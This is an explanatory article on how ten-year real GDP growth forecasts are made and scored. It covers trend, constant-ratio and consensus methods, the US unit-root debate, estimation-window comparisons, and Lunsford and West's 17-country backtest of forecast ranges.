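# Forecasting real economic growth ten years ahead: the record of trend, constant-ratio and consensus forecasts

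## What a ten-year growth forecast is and how it is scored

A ten-year growth forecast is an estimate of how fast an economy's output, or the wealth of its people, will grow over the next decade after inflation. Governments use these forecasts to plan budgets and pensions, and investors use them to decide how to divide savings between assets. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that prepares economic projections for the US Congress, forecasts growth up to 75 years ahead, partly to judge whether the fund for Social Security, the public pension system, will stay solvent (Müller and Watson, 2016, *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*).

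The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American figures, subtracts the goods and services used up in production, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts only once (BEA, *Gross domestic product (GDP)* glossary entry). Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so if GDP in current prices rises 5 percent while prices rise 3 percent, real GDP rises by just under 2 percent. GDP per person is GDP divided by the population. If an economy grows 2 percent a year and its population grows 0.5 percent, GDP per person grows about 1.5 percent, so forecasts of total growth and growth per person are not interchangeable.

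GDP is a flow over a year, while wealth is a stock at a date, made up of the houses, shares, businesses and savings that people own, minus their debts. Wealth can jump because share prices rise, with no matching change in what the economy produces.

### The average and the tenth year

Ten-year growth, as used here, means the average annual rate over the decade. If Y₀ is real GDP at the start and Y₁₀ is real GDP ten years later, then

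g = (Y₁₀ / Y₀)^(1/10) − 1.

A ten-year growth forecast predicts the average annual growth rate over the decade, which is the steady rate that would take the economy from its starting level to its final one. It does not predict growth in the tenth year. An economy that grows 4 percent a year for five years and then does not grow for the next five has averaged just under 2 percent a year. A forecast of 2 percent would be almost exactly right for the decade but two points too high for the tenth year.

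Ten-year average growth varies less than growth in a single year, because booms and recessions partly cancel out. Suppose each year's growth is independent of the others and has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 2.5 percentage points. The standard deviation of the ten-year average is then 2.5 / √10, or about 0.8 points.

An error in forecast average growth compounds over the ten years. Growth of 2 percent a year for ten years raises output by 21.9 percent, and growth of 3 percent raises it by 34.4 percent, so output ends up about 10 percent larger in the second case (1.344 / 1.219 = 1.10). Each percentage point of error in the average becomes roughly a 10 percent error in the final level, because the logarithm of final GDP equals the logarithm of today's GDP plus ten times average growth, measured in logarithms.

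Two 2026 forecasts of US real GDP growth over ten years differ by 0.3 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 3 percent of GDP over the decade. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of private and academic economists, gives a median forecast of 2.10 percent a year for 2026 to 2035. The two periods start a year apart, but that explains little of the gap. The survey panel also expects 1.9 percent growth in the single year 2029, which is a separate forecast with its own error.

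### Three families of method

**Trend extrapolation** assumes that growth over the next ten years will equal average growth over some past period, the estimation window. For a window of n years ending in the latest year T,

ĝ = (Y_T / Y_{T−n})^(1/n) − 1.

Only the two end years enter the formula, so the choice of starting year matters. If a slump left GDP 5 percent below normal in the starting year, a 20-year window overstates the trend by about a quarter of a point a year, compared with about 0.05 for a 100-year window. A forecaster can instead fit a straight line through the logarithm of GDP in every year of the window, but must then decide whether the economy will return to that line. For an economy 10 percent below it, a full return within the decade adds about one point a year to the forecast. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West,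 2024) includes a forecast with no such return, in which GDP grows at its past average rate from its current level. Economists call this a random walk with drift.

**Constant-ratio models** hold the ratio of two quantities fixed and derive one from the other. If X is the quantity wanted and Y the quantity with a forecast already to hand,

X̂_{T+10} = (X_T / Y_T) × Ŷ_{T+10}.

A constant-ratio forecast assumes that the ratio between two quantities will not change. If household wealth is five times income and income is forecast to grow 22 percent, wealth is forecast to grow 22 percent too. GDP can be forecast from capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) in the same way. With a capital–output ratio of 3, a rise in capital from 300 to 390 over ten years implies a rise in output from 100 to 130, or 2.7 percent a year. *Long-Run Restrictions and Survey Forecasts of Output, Consumption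 and Investment* (Clements 2015) applies a related idea to survey forecasts, adjusting them to fit the long-run relations between spending and output that growth theory implies. All such forecasts can be wrong because the quantity they start from is forecast badly or because the ratio changes. If wealth rises from five to six times income over the decade, the forecast of wealth growth will be almost two percentage points a year too low, even if the income forecast is exactly right.

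**Expert and consensus forecasts** rest on judgement, usually with a model underneath. The commonest model is growth accounting, which adds up the contributions of capital, labour and productivity:

g_Y = α·g_K + (1 − α)·g_L + g_A.

Here g_K and g_L are the growth rates of capital and labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital owners (often about a third), and g_A is the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. With α at one third, if capital grows 2.4 percent, labour 0.3 percent and productivity 0.8 percent, output grows 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.8 percent. CBO (2025) describes a procedure of this type for potential output, the most that the economy can sustainably produce, and a separate statistical model for actual output. The three growth rates need forecasts of their own. Labour is easier to forecast than productivity because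 most of the next decade's workers are already alive. For productivity, forecasters often use a past average, so the expert forecast includes a trend extrapolation.

A consensus forecast is the mean or median of many such predictions. Blue Chip, a commercial newsletter, averages about 50 private forecasts. The Philadelphia Fed has asked its panel for a ten-year growth forecast in every first-quarter survey since 1992, according to its *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) documentation. Its headline figure is the median. An extreme forecast moves the mean more than the median, so forecasts of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.2 percent have a mean of 2.4 percent but a median of 2.0 percent.

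Forecasters have different targets. CBO (2026) aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so a large tax cut the following year can cause a forecast error that CBO had no mandate to avoid. Private forecasters can also try to predict what lawmakers will do.

### Scoring five invented forecasts

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error is an overestimate. In a review of its own forecasts, CBO (2023) gives the example of its January 2017 projection that growth would average 2.2 percent over 2017 and 2018. Growth averaged 2.6 percent, so the error was −0.4 percentage points.

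A single error is weak evidence about how well a method forecasts. Suppose a country grew 3.0 percent a year in the 1950s. At the start of each later decade, a forecaster predicts that growth will equal the average of all the decades so far, and gives a range of 1.2 percentage points either side, intended to contain the outcome 68 percent of the time.

| Decade | Forecast (% a year) | Outcome (% a year) | Error (points) | Outcome inside range? |
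|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Yes |
| 1970s | 2.5 | 4.0 | −1.5 | No |
| 1980s | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | Yes |
| 1990s | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 | No |
| 2000s | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | Yes |

The average error is the mean of the five errors, +0.5 points, so these forecasts were too high on average. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in this measure. The errors for the 1960s, 1970s and 2000s add up to zero, and the apparent upward bias comes entirely from the 1990s.

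Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss, regardless of direction. This forecaster's squared errors are 1.00, 2.25, 0, 6.25 and 0.25. They average 1.95, and the square root of that is an RMSE of 1.4 points. Squaring gives big misses extra weight, and the 1990s account for almost two-thirds of the total. The average squared error is the sum of two parts, the square of the average error (0.25) and the scatter of the errors around that average (1.70). Correcting the tendency to forecast too high would therefore have reduced the RMSE very little.

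Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast range. Here it is three out of five, or 60 percent, which is as close to the intended 68 percent as five cases allow. The width of a range also matters, because a range from −10 to +10 percent would contain every outcome but would not be useful. When a forecaster's past errors centre on zero and roughly follow a bell curve, a range of one RMSE either side should contain about two-thirds of outcomes, and CBO builds its published ranges this way. When the average error reaches 0.3 of the RMSE, CBO switches to another measure of spread, because the RMSE then reflects a good deal of bias. The ratio for the invented forecasts is 0.36, so CBO's rule would require the other measure.

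In a backtest, a forecaster today makes forecasts for past dates, using only data from before each date. Lunsford and West's backtest of growth in GDP per person, for example, starts with data for 1871 to 1918, forecasts average growth for 1919 to 1928, then moves forward a year and repeats. The rule about earlier data is easy to break by accident. Using the average over all six decades, 2.4 percent, as every forecast would lower the RMSE from 1.4 to 1.2, but nobody in 1960 could have known that average. Choosing the best-performing estimation window after seeing all the results is a subtler form of the same mistake.

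### Naive benchmarks

Whether an RMSE of 1.4 points is good depends on how hard the country's growth is to forecast. An RMSE of 0.5 would be poor for an economy whose growth always lies between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, but very good for one whose growth swings between 1 and 9 percent. Forecasters therefore compare a method with a naive benchmark, which is a simple forecasting rule. Franses (2019) calls such comparisons common practice and notes that the usual benchmark is a random walk, which uses the last observed value as the forecast.

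For ten-year growth, the equivalent naive rule is to repeat the previous decade's rate. In the invented country, this gives forecasts of 3.0, 2.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5 percent, with an RMSE of 1.7. The long average has an RMSE of 1.4, about 18 percent lower. Yet the naive rule has the smaller average error, +0.2 against +0.5, because its larger misses happen to offset each other. Average error alone would therefore rank the two methods in the wrong order.

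The benchmark must also be reasonably hard to beat. Applied to the level of GDP, the last-value rule implies zero growth, which almost any method will beat in a growing economy. The long-run average of growth is harder to beat and just as easy to calculate. The benchmark should also use the same information as the forecast it is compared with. In a study of its survey's accuracy, the Philadelphia Fed estimated its benchmark models on the data that the panelists would have had at the time.

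### Why a century holds about ten cases

Forecasters who test ten-year predictions usually make one for every year, so that they have more forecasts to test. Lunsford and West obtain 93 growth forecasts per country, with outcomes running from 1919–1928 to 2011–2020. Neighbouring decades share nine of their ten years, so the sample is effectively much smaller than 93, and one deep recession can make ten forecasts in a row less accurate. Even if growth in one year were unrelated to growth in the next, the averages for 1919–1928 and 1920–1929 would have a correlation of 0.9.

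The years from 1919 to 2020 contain only ten separate decades, and the 93 overlapping outcomes carry about as much information on average growth as nine or ten independent ones. This limits what any backtest can establish. If a method's ranges are built to contain 68 percent of outcomes and do so in the long run, the share they contain over ten independent decades will still have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a score of 55 or 80 percent is consistent with a sound method. Data from several countries help, but less than their number suggests, because wars and world recessions affect many of them at once.

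*New Methods for Inference in Long-Run Predictive Regressions* (Hjalmarsson, 2006) finds that, in tests of whether a variable predicts long-run outcomes, dividing the usual test statistic by the square root of the horizon corrects for the overlap between outcome periods. For ten-year outcomes in annual data, that means dividing by 3.2, which is enough to make many results that look convincing statistically insignificant. *Low-Frequency Econometrics* (Müller and Watson, 2015) reduces 272 quarters of US data to twelve weighted averages that capture movements lasting longer than about eleven years. It argues that 65 years of data contain only a modest amount of information about the long run, however often statisticians collect them.

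### Which outcome counts

A forecast's score also depends on which data vintage, or version of the GDP figures available on a given date, is used as the outcome. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after first publishing it as better data arrive, and sometimes they change the definition. In 1999, for instance, BEA began to count business and government spending on software as investment, and therefore as part of GDP.

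If statisticians later raise the invented country's growth in the 1990s from 0.5 to 1.0 percent, the error for that decade shrinks from 2.5 to 2.0 points and the RMSE falls from 1.4 to 1.2, although the forecast is unchanged. The revision also changes the data used to make later forecasts. A backtest on the revised figures would give a forecast of 2.6 percent for the 2000s, whereas a forecaster working in 2000 would have forecast 2.5 percent.

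Figures published soon after the forecast period match the definitions the forecaster had in mind, while the latest figures are presumably closer to the truth and treat all years alike. CBO scores itself on the latest data, which gives its two-year growth forecasts an RMSE of 1.3 points, compared with 1.2 on the early figures. Lunsford and West also use only the latest vintage, for both inputs and outcomes, so their backtest gives each model cleaner data than a forecaster at the time would have had.

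## Extending the growth line of the United States since 1870

Trend extrapolation is most likely to work for the United States, where GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since 1870. Steady growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the American record stays close to one, apart from a deep fall in the 1930s and a spike during the Second World War. Other rich countries' records deviate more. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared growth in 1900–1929 with growth in 1950–1987 for 14 of them. Growth had risen by a statistically significant amount in six, and then slowed again in four of those six.

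### Jones's test

Charles Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who had good figures for GDP per person back to 1880, fitted a straight line through their logarithms, and extended it 58 years to 1987. The line ends only about 5 percent above the actual 1987 figure, an error in the growth rate of less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987.

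Jones was testing growth theories rather than forecasting. Several models of the time implied that a lasting rise in investment, schooling or research would permanently raise the growth rate. Many of these had risen a great deal since 1950, yet growth had not. Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had caused a large and lasting change in American growth, or the effects had somehow cancelled out. He also warned that his estimates were imprecise. Average growth was only 0.1 points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points, so he could not rule out a doubling of the growth rate.

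The 5 percent miss also depends on which version of the data is used. Jones used estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison published in the 1980s. Maddison later revised them, and the blog post *US Real Per Capita GDP from 1870–2001* (2012) reproduces a later version. A line through those figures for 1880 to 1929 has a similar slope, about 1.8 percent a year, but ends 14 percent below Maddison's revised figure for 1987. If official growth rates replace Maddison's from 1929 on, the line ends 30 percent too low.

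Real GDP per person grew 2.35 percent a year from 1929 to 1987, according to the official data (the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* divided by its *Population* series). Jones's figure was 1.75 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is a change in method. Older figures valued every year's output at the prices of one recent year, which gives little weight to goods that were once expensive and became cheap as production soared. The current index compares each year with the next at the prices of the time, then links these comparisons. Jones's extrapolation therefore looked more accurate with the older figures than it does today.

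Jones has since restated the steady growth trend several times, with qualifications. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002), he calls a constant trend a reasonable first approximation but notes departures from it, with growth of 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.20 percent in the 1950s and 1960s, and 1.74 percent after 1970. Fernald and Jones (2014) draw a trend line of 1.95 percent a year from 1870 to 2012. Jones gives a rate of around 2 percent for the past 150 years in both a 2022 review and his paper for the Federal Reserve's 2023 Jackson Hole symposium, which is summarised in Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023).

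The average covers three periods with different growth rates. With Maddison's figures up to 1929 and official ones afterwards, GDP per person grew 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.3 percent from 1929 to 2007 and 1.3 percent from 2007 to 2025. The figures for the first period are the least certain. Official estimates begin in 1929, as Rhode and Sutch explain in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*, and everything earlier is a reconstruction. In Maddison's series, growth stays between 1.4 and 1.9 percent every year from 1871 to 1890, but is 7.5 percent in 1892 and −6.7 percent in 1893. Real economies do not grow as steadily as the series does in those first twenty years, so the early annual figures are probably interpolations between a few benchmark years.

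### Two meanings of "trend"

Forecasters who agree that trend growth is 2 percent can still disagree about the next decade. Let y be the logarithm of GDP per person and g the trend growth rate. If output returns to a fixed line, then

y_t = a + g·t + u_t,

where u is a temporary deviation that fades away. The forecast made in year T for ten years later ignores where output is now:

ŷ_{T+10} = a + g·(T + 10).

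If output instead follows a random walk with drift, then

y_t = y_{t−1} + g + e_t.

Each year's surprise, e, stays in the level for good, and the forecast starts from the current level:

ŷ_{T+10} = y_T + 10·g.

The return-to-line and random-walk forecasts agree when output is on its line and differ after a slump or a boom. Suppose GDP per person is on its line at 100, trend growth is 2 percent, and a slump cuts output to 95. The return-to-line forecast for ten years later is still 121.9, so growth must average 2.5 percent a year. In the random-walk forecast the 5 percent loss is permanent, so growth averages 2.0 percent and output reaches 115.8. If half of the loss is permanent, growth averages about 2.3 percent. After a boom, the return-to-line forecast is the lower one.

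The random walk also implies wider forecast ranges over long horizons, because shocks pile up instead of fading.

### Which version fits American data

Until the early 1980s most economists assumed a fixed growth line, which *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP* (1993) describes as the common practice of theorists of every school. (GNP, gross national product, is an older measure of output that is close to GDP for the United States.) Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser challenged the assumption in 1982 by testing whether output has a "unit root", meaning that the whole of a shock carries over from one year to the next, as in a random walk. For American output they could not reject this hypothesis in favour of a fixed line.

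Failing to reject a unit root does not show that one exists. If 90 percent of a deviation from the growth line survives each year, output does return to the line, but 35 percent of the deviation remains after ten years. A few decades of data are hardly enough to distinguish such a slow return from a shock that never fades.

Longer records seemed to settle the matter against the random walk. Summers and a co-author (1988), in *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, rejected it using a century of output per person, although shocks in more recent decades looked far more lasting. *Further Investigation of the Uncertain Unit Root in GNP* found no clear answer in quarterly postwar data, but with annual data for 1869 to 1986 it rejected the unit root and did not reject the trend line. Diebold and Senhadji (1996), in *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet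 Again*, also rejected the unit root using long data, and criticised colleagues who treated the question as unanswerable.

Two papers raise good objections to this long-run evidence. *Further Evidence on the Uncertain (Fractional) Unit Root in Real GNP* takes Diebold and Senhadji's data and makes the fixed line the null hypothesis instead of the random walk. It finds that the data reject the fixed line too, so neither simple model fits well. Nelson and Murray (1997), in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*, showed that unusual events which move output for only one period can make these tests reject a random walk even when output follows one. A century of American data includes some very unusual events. Official GDP per person fell 29 percent between 1929 and 1933, then rose to more than two and a half times its 1933 level by 1944.

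Cushman (2016), in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, tested total GDP rather than GDP per person. In the studies he collected, 12 of 33 test results had rejected the unit root, but economists who run many tests on one series will get some rejections by chance. Cushman ran 42 tests on data for 1947 to 2007, allowing for these chance rejections and for the tendency of individual tests to reject too often. Taken together, the tests did not reject the unit root at the 5 percent level.

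He also compared forecasts. Models with a unit root usually did better than fixed-line models over the postwar period, especially in forecasting the recoveries from seven recessions. The best of them used consumer spending to estimate how much of a slump would last, because households tend to cut spending on services and everyday goods when they expect to be poorer for a long time. If GDP falls and this spending holds up, the model treats most of the fall as temporary and forecasts a rebound. It therefore assumes neither a full return to the line nor a pure random walk.

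### The test after 2007

The dispute became public in 2009, when the incoming Obama administration forecast a strong recovery from the financial crisis. As Cushman recounts, the economist Greg Mankiw objected that a probable unit root made this doubtful. Brad DeLong and Paul Krugman replied that the shocks behind this recession were temporary.

Official GDP per person fell 4 percent between 2007 and 2009 and did not pass its 2007 level until 2013. It was below a line rising 2 percent a year from 2007 by 8 percent in 2009, 11 percent in 2017 and 12 percent in 2025.

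A forecaster at the end of 2009 who expected a full return to that line by 2019 would have predicted growth of 2.8 percent a year. Actual growth was 1.7 percent, so this forecast would have been about 1.2 points too high, compared with about 0.3 points for a forecast of 2 percent growth from the 2009 level.

After the Depression, by contrast, GDP per person did return to its earlier growth line. By 1941 it was above a 2 percent line drawn from 1929, although rearmament had by then begun to raise output. One return to the line and one failure to return, under such different conditions, cannot establish a general rule.

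The recession may not explain all of the 2 percent line's failure after 2007. Growth in GDP per person had already slowed to 1.5 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, so the line was probably too steep before the crisis began. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts*, a 2015 post, makes a similar point about total GDP: simple projections changed little from the 1890s to 2000, and the bad news about long-run growth came after that. The post leaves open whether short recessions have lasting effects. Growth in GDP per person has been nearer its old rate since 2014, at 1.8 percent a year up to 2025. It was also 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* series. Although the growth rate has largely recovered, GDP per person has not returned to the old trend line.

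### Three estimation windows at four dates

A forecaster who extrapolates from the current level still has to choose an estimation window. The table below gives forecasts of GDP per person made at the end of 1972, 1999, 2007 and 2014 from windows of 10, 30 and 100 years. It uses Maddison's data up to 1929, joined to the official data from then on. Like Lunsford and West's backtest, the comparison uses today's revised figures. All numbers are percent a year, with errors in brackets calculated from unrounded figures.

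| Forecast made at the end of | Growth over the next ten years | 10-year window | 30-year window | 100-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1.34 | 3.03 (+1.69) | 2.09 (+0.74) | 2.06 (+0.72) |
| 1999 | 0.93 | 1.97 (+1.04) | 2.08 (+1.14) | 2.16 (+1.22) |
| 2007 | 0.77 | 2.06 (+1.29) | 2.04 (+1.27) | 2.07 (+1.30) |
| 2014 | 1.86 | 0.82 (−1.04) | 1.68 (−0.18) | 2.15 (+0.29) |
| Average error | | +0.74 | +0.74 | +0.88 |
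| RMSE | | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The 30-year window has the lowest RMSE, narrowly ahead of the 100-year window, and the 10-year window is clearly the worst. The ranking varies by date, with the 100-year window best in 1972, the 10-year window in 1999, and the 30-year window in 2007 and 2014. In 1972 and 2007 the best two windows were 0.02 points apart, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

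The 10-year window did badly because it extended the latest decade's growth even when that decade was unusual. The 1972 forecast was too high because it projected the 1960s boom into a decade with two oil shocks and deep recessions. The 2014 forecast was too low because its window, 2004 to 2014, included the financial crisis. These errors partly cancel, so the 10-year window's average error looks no worse than the 30-year window's.

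The 100-year forecasts stay between 2.06 and 2.16 percent, while the outcomes range from 0.77 to 1.86 percent. Such stable forecasts are a sensible way to avoid overreacting to the last decade, but they give almost no information about whether growth will be fast or slow in the next.

Small changes in the dates alter the comparison between the 30-year and 100-year windows. If the first forecast is made at the end of 1973 instead of 1972, the 30-year window starts in 1943 instead of 1942. Output per person rose 15 percent between those two war years, so the later start lowers the 30-year forecast from 2.09 to 1.75 percent. Its error is then +0.51 percentage points, against +0.85 for the 100-year window, so the 30-year window is clearly more accurate instead of tied.

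The choice of dates also explains much of the bias. Ten of the twelve forecasts are too high, but 1972, 1999 and 2007 all came late in an expansion, shortly before a recession. At the end of 1982, deep in a recession, the 10-, 30- and 100-year windows gave forecasts of 1.34, 1.95 and 2.03 percent, all below the 2.55 percent that growth averaged over the next ten years. Adding 1982 to the four dates brings the RMSEs of the 30-year and 100-year windows to 0.88 and 0.90. Five dates are too few to show which of two such close methods is more accurate, especially when the decades after 1999 and 2007 both include the same financial crisis.

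### How a close fit over a century hides large ten-year errors

The scale of the chart partly explains why growth since 1870 looks so steady. GDP per person in 2025 was about 20 times its 1870 level. On a logarithmic chart covering that whole rise, a gap of 10 percent between output and its line takes up about 3 percent of the chart's height, so a reader would barely notice it. Yet a 10 percent gap that opens over ten years is an error of about one percentage point a year.

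Output per person was about $55,600 in 2007, in 2017 prices, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series. The 100-year window's forecast of 2.07 percent annual growth implied about $68,200 per person in 2017, but the actual figure was $60,000. The forecast was 14 percent too high after ten years, a larger percentage error than Jones reported after 58 years.

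Averaging over a century also hides errors. A decade of growth one point below normal lowers the century's average by only 0.1 points, and fast and slow decades offset each other. The average can therefore stay near 2 percent while growth in individual decades varies widely. In the official figures that *U.S. Economic Growth* tabulates, growth per person averaged 2.96 percent a year in 1961–1970 and 0.82 percent in 2001–2010.

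Even a perfect estimate of the long-run average would not have removed these errors. Growth averaged 1.88 percent a year across the seven decades from 1951 to 2020 in that table. A forecaster who had known this in 1950 and forecast it for every decade would still have had an RMSE of 0.65 percentage points, and would have missed the 1960s and the 2000s by more than a point each.

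## Simple statistical models in 17 countries, 1919 to 2020

Even a forecaster who knew a country's long-run average growth in advance would miss some decades by a percentage point or more, so a useful ten-year forecast needs a range as well as a central figure. The broadest test of such ranges is Lunsford and West's backtest, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026. It covers growth in GDP per person in Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and 13 western European countries. It also covers nine other variables, including inflation, interest rates and population growth, for a total of 136 national series.

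The backtest compares six models that forecast a variable using only its own past values. It covers averages over 10, 25 and 50 years. Lunsford and West run each model twice, once with an estimation window of the latest 48 years and once with all the years since 1871, so each model produces 34 sets of ten-year GDP growth forecasts across the 17 countries.

Every forecast comes with a range that should contain the outcome 68 percent of the time. Lunsford and West avoided 90 percent ranges because an accurate one would miss the outcome in only about one of the ten separate decades, too few misses to judge a model by.

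### Six models and a confusing name

Let x_t be growth in year t, n the number of years in the estimation window and h the number of years ahead. The simplest model treats each year's growth as a fresh draw around a fixed average:

x_t = μ + u_t.

Economists call it the iid model, for "independent and identically distributed". Its forecast is average growth over the window, x̄, and its 68 percent range depends on σ, the standard deviation of annual growth:

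x̄ ± σ·√(1/h + 1/n).

The 1/h term allows for chance variation in growth over the coming decade, and the 1/n term allows for error in the estimated average. With 48 years of data and a σ of 2.4 points, which is the US figure since 1947, the ten-year range is about 0.8 points either side of the average.

The iid model of growth is the same as a random walk with drift in the level of GDP. Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon recommended it for long-range forecasting in 2007. They plotted its forecasts of GDP 10 and 15 years ahead, and according to Lunsford and West the outcomes almost always fell inside the 90 percent ranges. This is weak evidence for the model, because outcomes would also fall inside ranges that were much too wide.

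The model that Lunsford and West call a "random walk" is a different one. In it the growth rate itself wanders:

x_t = x_{t−1} + u_t.

The "wandering-growth" model forecasts that growth over the next decade will equal last year's growth. After a 3 percent slump, for example, it predicts ten years of decline at that rate. In this model every change in growth is permanent, so the forecast ranges are very wide. If American growth were independent from year to year, with the same σ of 2.4 points, the model would give a ten-year range of about 6.7 points either side of its forecast.

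The AR(1) model, short for first-order autoregression, lets part of each year's departure from the average carry over into the next year:

x_t = ρ₀ + ρ₁·x_{t−1} + u_t.

If m is the long-run average that these numbers imply, ρ₀ / (1 − ρ₁), the forecast of average growth over h years is

m + (1/h)·(ρ₁ + ρ₁² + … + ρ₁^h)·(x_T − m).

The median estimate of ρ₁, the carry-over from one year's GDP growth to the next, was 0.24. A year in which growth falls 3 points short of the average therefore lowers the ten-year forecast by only 0.1 points. Carry-over affects the range more, because good and bad years come in short runs and cancel less completely. This widens the American range from 0.8 to about 1.0 points on either side of the forecast.

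The other three models come from Müller and Watson, and they differ in how long a change in growth lasts. MW0 assumes that it fades quickly. Its forecast is the past average, as in the iid model, but its range is

x̄ ± t·s·√(1/h + 1/n),

where s measures the slow movements in growth instead of the year-to-year ones, and t is a multiplier, close to 1 for a range of this kind, that allows for having few slow movements to measure. MW1 assumes that growth wanders. MWd considers a whole set of possibilities between and around these two, and gives most weight to those that fit the data best.

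### How often the ranges contained the outcome

In their main results, Lunsford and West pool GDP growth with productivity growth, inflation, money growth, population growth and share returns. They call these six variables plausibly stationary, meaning that each tends to return to a stable average. The iid model looks poor for this group because its ten-year ranges contained only 50 percent of outcomes in the median case.

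That figure pools several variables and is a poor guide to GDP. Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) reports each variable separately, and the iid model's coverage for GDP growth was 65 percent. The pooled result was low because the model did badly on population growth (28 percent), money growth (41 percent) and inflation (48 percent), all of which move in long swings. The table gives median coverage in percent, against a target of 68. The last column compares the average width of each model's ranges with that of the iid model's.

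| Model | Six variables, 10 years | GDP growth, 10 years | GDP growth, 25 years | GDP growth, 50 years | Width, six variables, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iid | 50 | 65 | 70 | 43 | 1.00 |
| MW0 | 64 | 69 | 69 | 58 | 1.39 |
| AR(1) | 70 | 70 | 72 | 58 | 1.42 |
| MWd | 73 | 71 | 65 | 45 | 1.56 |
| MW1 | 77 | 76 | 88 | 92 | 2.73 |
| Wandering growth | 95 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 6.64 |

For GDP growth ten years ahead, the forecast ranges of the iid, MW0, AR(1) and MWd models all contain a share of outcomes within three percentage points of the target. The wandering-growth model's ranges contain almost every outcome, but only because they are so wide.

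Results vary a good deal between countries. For the AR(1) model, the middle half of the 34 coverage rates for GDP runs from 61 to 80 percent. Each country has so few separate decades that luck alone could produce this much variation, so the backtest is not good evidence that the model suits some of these countries better than others.

Lunsford and West also use a score, devised by the statistician Robert Winkler, that penalises both wide ranges and misses. For a 68 percent range, the score is the width of the range plus 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, so lower is better. Over ten years, the median scores of the iid, MW0, AR(1) and MWd models for the six variables are within 2 percent of each other. The wandering-growth model's score is about three times as high. The iid model's ranges miss more often, but they are narrow enough to make up for it.

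None of the models improved much on the past average as a central forecast. For the same six variables over ten years, the AR(1) model's median RMSE equaled that of the past average, MWd's was 2 percent higher, and the wandering-growth model's was twice as high. Yet the wandering-growth model had by far the smallest average error in the median case, less than a third of the iid model's. Last year's growth is a very poor guide to any one decade, but the booms and slumps the model projects from it largely cancel out over 93 forecasts.

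Calibration gets worse as the horizon lengthens. The simple models still do reasonably well for GDP growth at 25 years, though the century from 1919 contains only four separate periods of that length. It contains only two 50-year periods, and Lunsford and West conclude that no model is well calibrated at that horizon. The iid model's 50-year ranges contained 43 percent of outcomes for GDP growth. Across the six stationary variables, 53 percent of 50-year outcomes landed in the top fifth of the iid model's forecast distribution, compared with the 20 percent expected from a well-calibrated model, so most of the failures at this horizon were forecasts that were too low. Many of those forecasts started between the wars and ran into the postwar decades, so the failures may reflect one historical episode counted many times.

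The ten-year results come from 17 countries that are all rich today, so they leave out countries whose growth collapsed and never recovered. The result for growth also does not hold for every economic series. For the ratio of investment to GDP, the wandering model's ten-year ranges contained 74 percent of outcomes, while the iid model's contained only 5 percent.

### Measuring uncertainty from slow movements

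The iid range uses year-to-year variation in growth to estimate how much ten-year averages vary. This is reliable only if growth in one year is independent of growth in other years. Müller and Watson's method uses the slow movements in growth directly, in four steps.

They begin with average growth over the whole sample.

Next they measure how growth has moved around that average over long periods, using cosine waves. For wave j and a sample of n years, they compute the weighted average

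X_j = (1/n)·Σ √2·cos(πj(t − ½)/n)·x_t.

The first wave starts high and ends low, so X₁ is positive if growth was faster early in the sample than late. The second wave is high at both ends and low in the middle. Wave j has a cycle of 2n/j years. For the 68 years from 1947 to 2014, the twelve waves that Müller and Watson use have cycles from 136 years down to about 11. They discard faster movements because a recession that is over within three years is of little use for predicting average growth over the next decade.

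The third step is to infer persistence from the sizes of the twelve numbers. If changes in growth fade quickly, all twelve should be of similar size apart from chance. If growth wanders, the slowest waves should have the largest values. If fast growth tends to follow slow growth, as it does when GDP returns to a fixed trend line, the slowest waves should have the smallest. Müller and Watson summarise the pattern in one parameter, d, which is 0 if changes fade quickly, 1 if growth wanders, and negative if growth partly makes up for earlier shortfalls.

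Twelve numbers are too few to estimate d precisely. For American GDP per person, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, while values above 0.6 make the data about twenty times less likely than a d of 0 does. The choice of d affects the central forecast as well as the range around it. In 2014, output was far below its trend line from before the financial crisis. A d of −0.4 therefore gave a central growth forecast above the historical average, because GDP would be catching up, and a positive d gave one below it, because the recent slow growth would persist. These data do not settle the old argument over whether GDP returns to its trend line.

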